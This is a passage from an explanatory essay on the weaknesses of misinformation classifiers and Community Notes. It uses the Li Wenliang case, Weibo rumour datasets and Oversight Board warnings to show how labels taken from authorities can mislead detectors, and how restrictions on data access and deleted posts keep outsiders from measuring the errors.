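Having a person review flagged posts offers little protection if that person must follow an official line. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in the Chinese city of Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat group that seven people had caught SARS. Police reprimanded him for making false statements. The disease was COVID-19, which a related virus causes, so Li was right about the danger even though he misidentified the disease. On 31 December, Wuhan's health authority said that it had found no clear evidence of transmission between people, but such transmission was soon confirmed. The police withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after Li had died of COVID-19.

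A classifier that treated official statements as the truth would have labelled Li's warning false and the authority's reassurance true. More data from the same authority would have reinforced the error. Labelling both "unverified" would have been correct, and would have left doctors free to discuss the cases.

The "rumours" in the Weibo datasets are posts that the platform ruled against. Some of those rulings were surely correct, and many concern harmless subjects such as food. But in China, spreading a false report of an epidemic can lead to prison, so users have reason to keep quiet about true reports that officials might deny. A detector trained on the rulings could help the authorities find people to punish as well as claims to correct.

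Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, call for developers to take more responsibility for such choices, including whose verdicts a classifier should learn from. That question also arises in democracies. Casanova and Alvarez took their definition of a rumour from a government agency's list, which is a sensible way to study well-documented falsehoods about elections. But one item on the list is the claim that voting software is untested and easy to manipulate, so a detector built on it might flag a report of a real flaw in a particular machine.

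Community Notes avoids a single official arbiter but has its own risks. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its content decisions, warned that notes could contribute to harm in repressive states, violent conflicts and countries with large disinformation networks. It asked Meta to assess each country separately and not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, on which notes often rely. The notes algorithm looks for agreement among raters with different views, so it offers little protection where people are afraid to disagree with the government or where an organised group controls many accounts.

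### What outsiders can test

Independent researchers could examine AI-written notes on X because the company publishes the notes, their ratings and their history. R Street Institute analysed 423,915 notes and 35.5 million ratings. Indicator points out that Meta and TikTok copied Community Notes without this transparency. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to give researchers access to data from the US programme before expanding the programme to countries where the risks may be higher.

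Access to posts is more restricted than access to notes. Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, and X's terms prohibit developers from using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation model. Casanova and Alvarez had to collect Truth Social posts through a network of proxy servers and cannot publish the full dataset, partly because of the platform's terms. Other researchers can inspect their code but cannot easily rerun it on the same 15 million posts.

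Deletion also makes a detector's errors harder to measure. Of the 500 Weibo rumours that Cui and Jia looked up, 416 had lost their source posts, so anyone collecting data afterwards would find mainly the rumours that the platform had missed or chosen to leave. A true report removed by mistake would be missing too, so the most serious errors are the hardest for outsiders to count. To measure them, researchers would need a random sample of everything a detector had scored, including deleted posts and posts it had not flagged. Neither Meta's public descriptions of its system nor X's public notes data contain such a sample.
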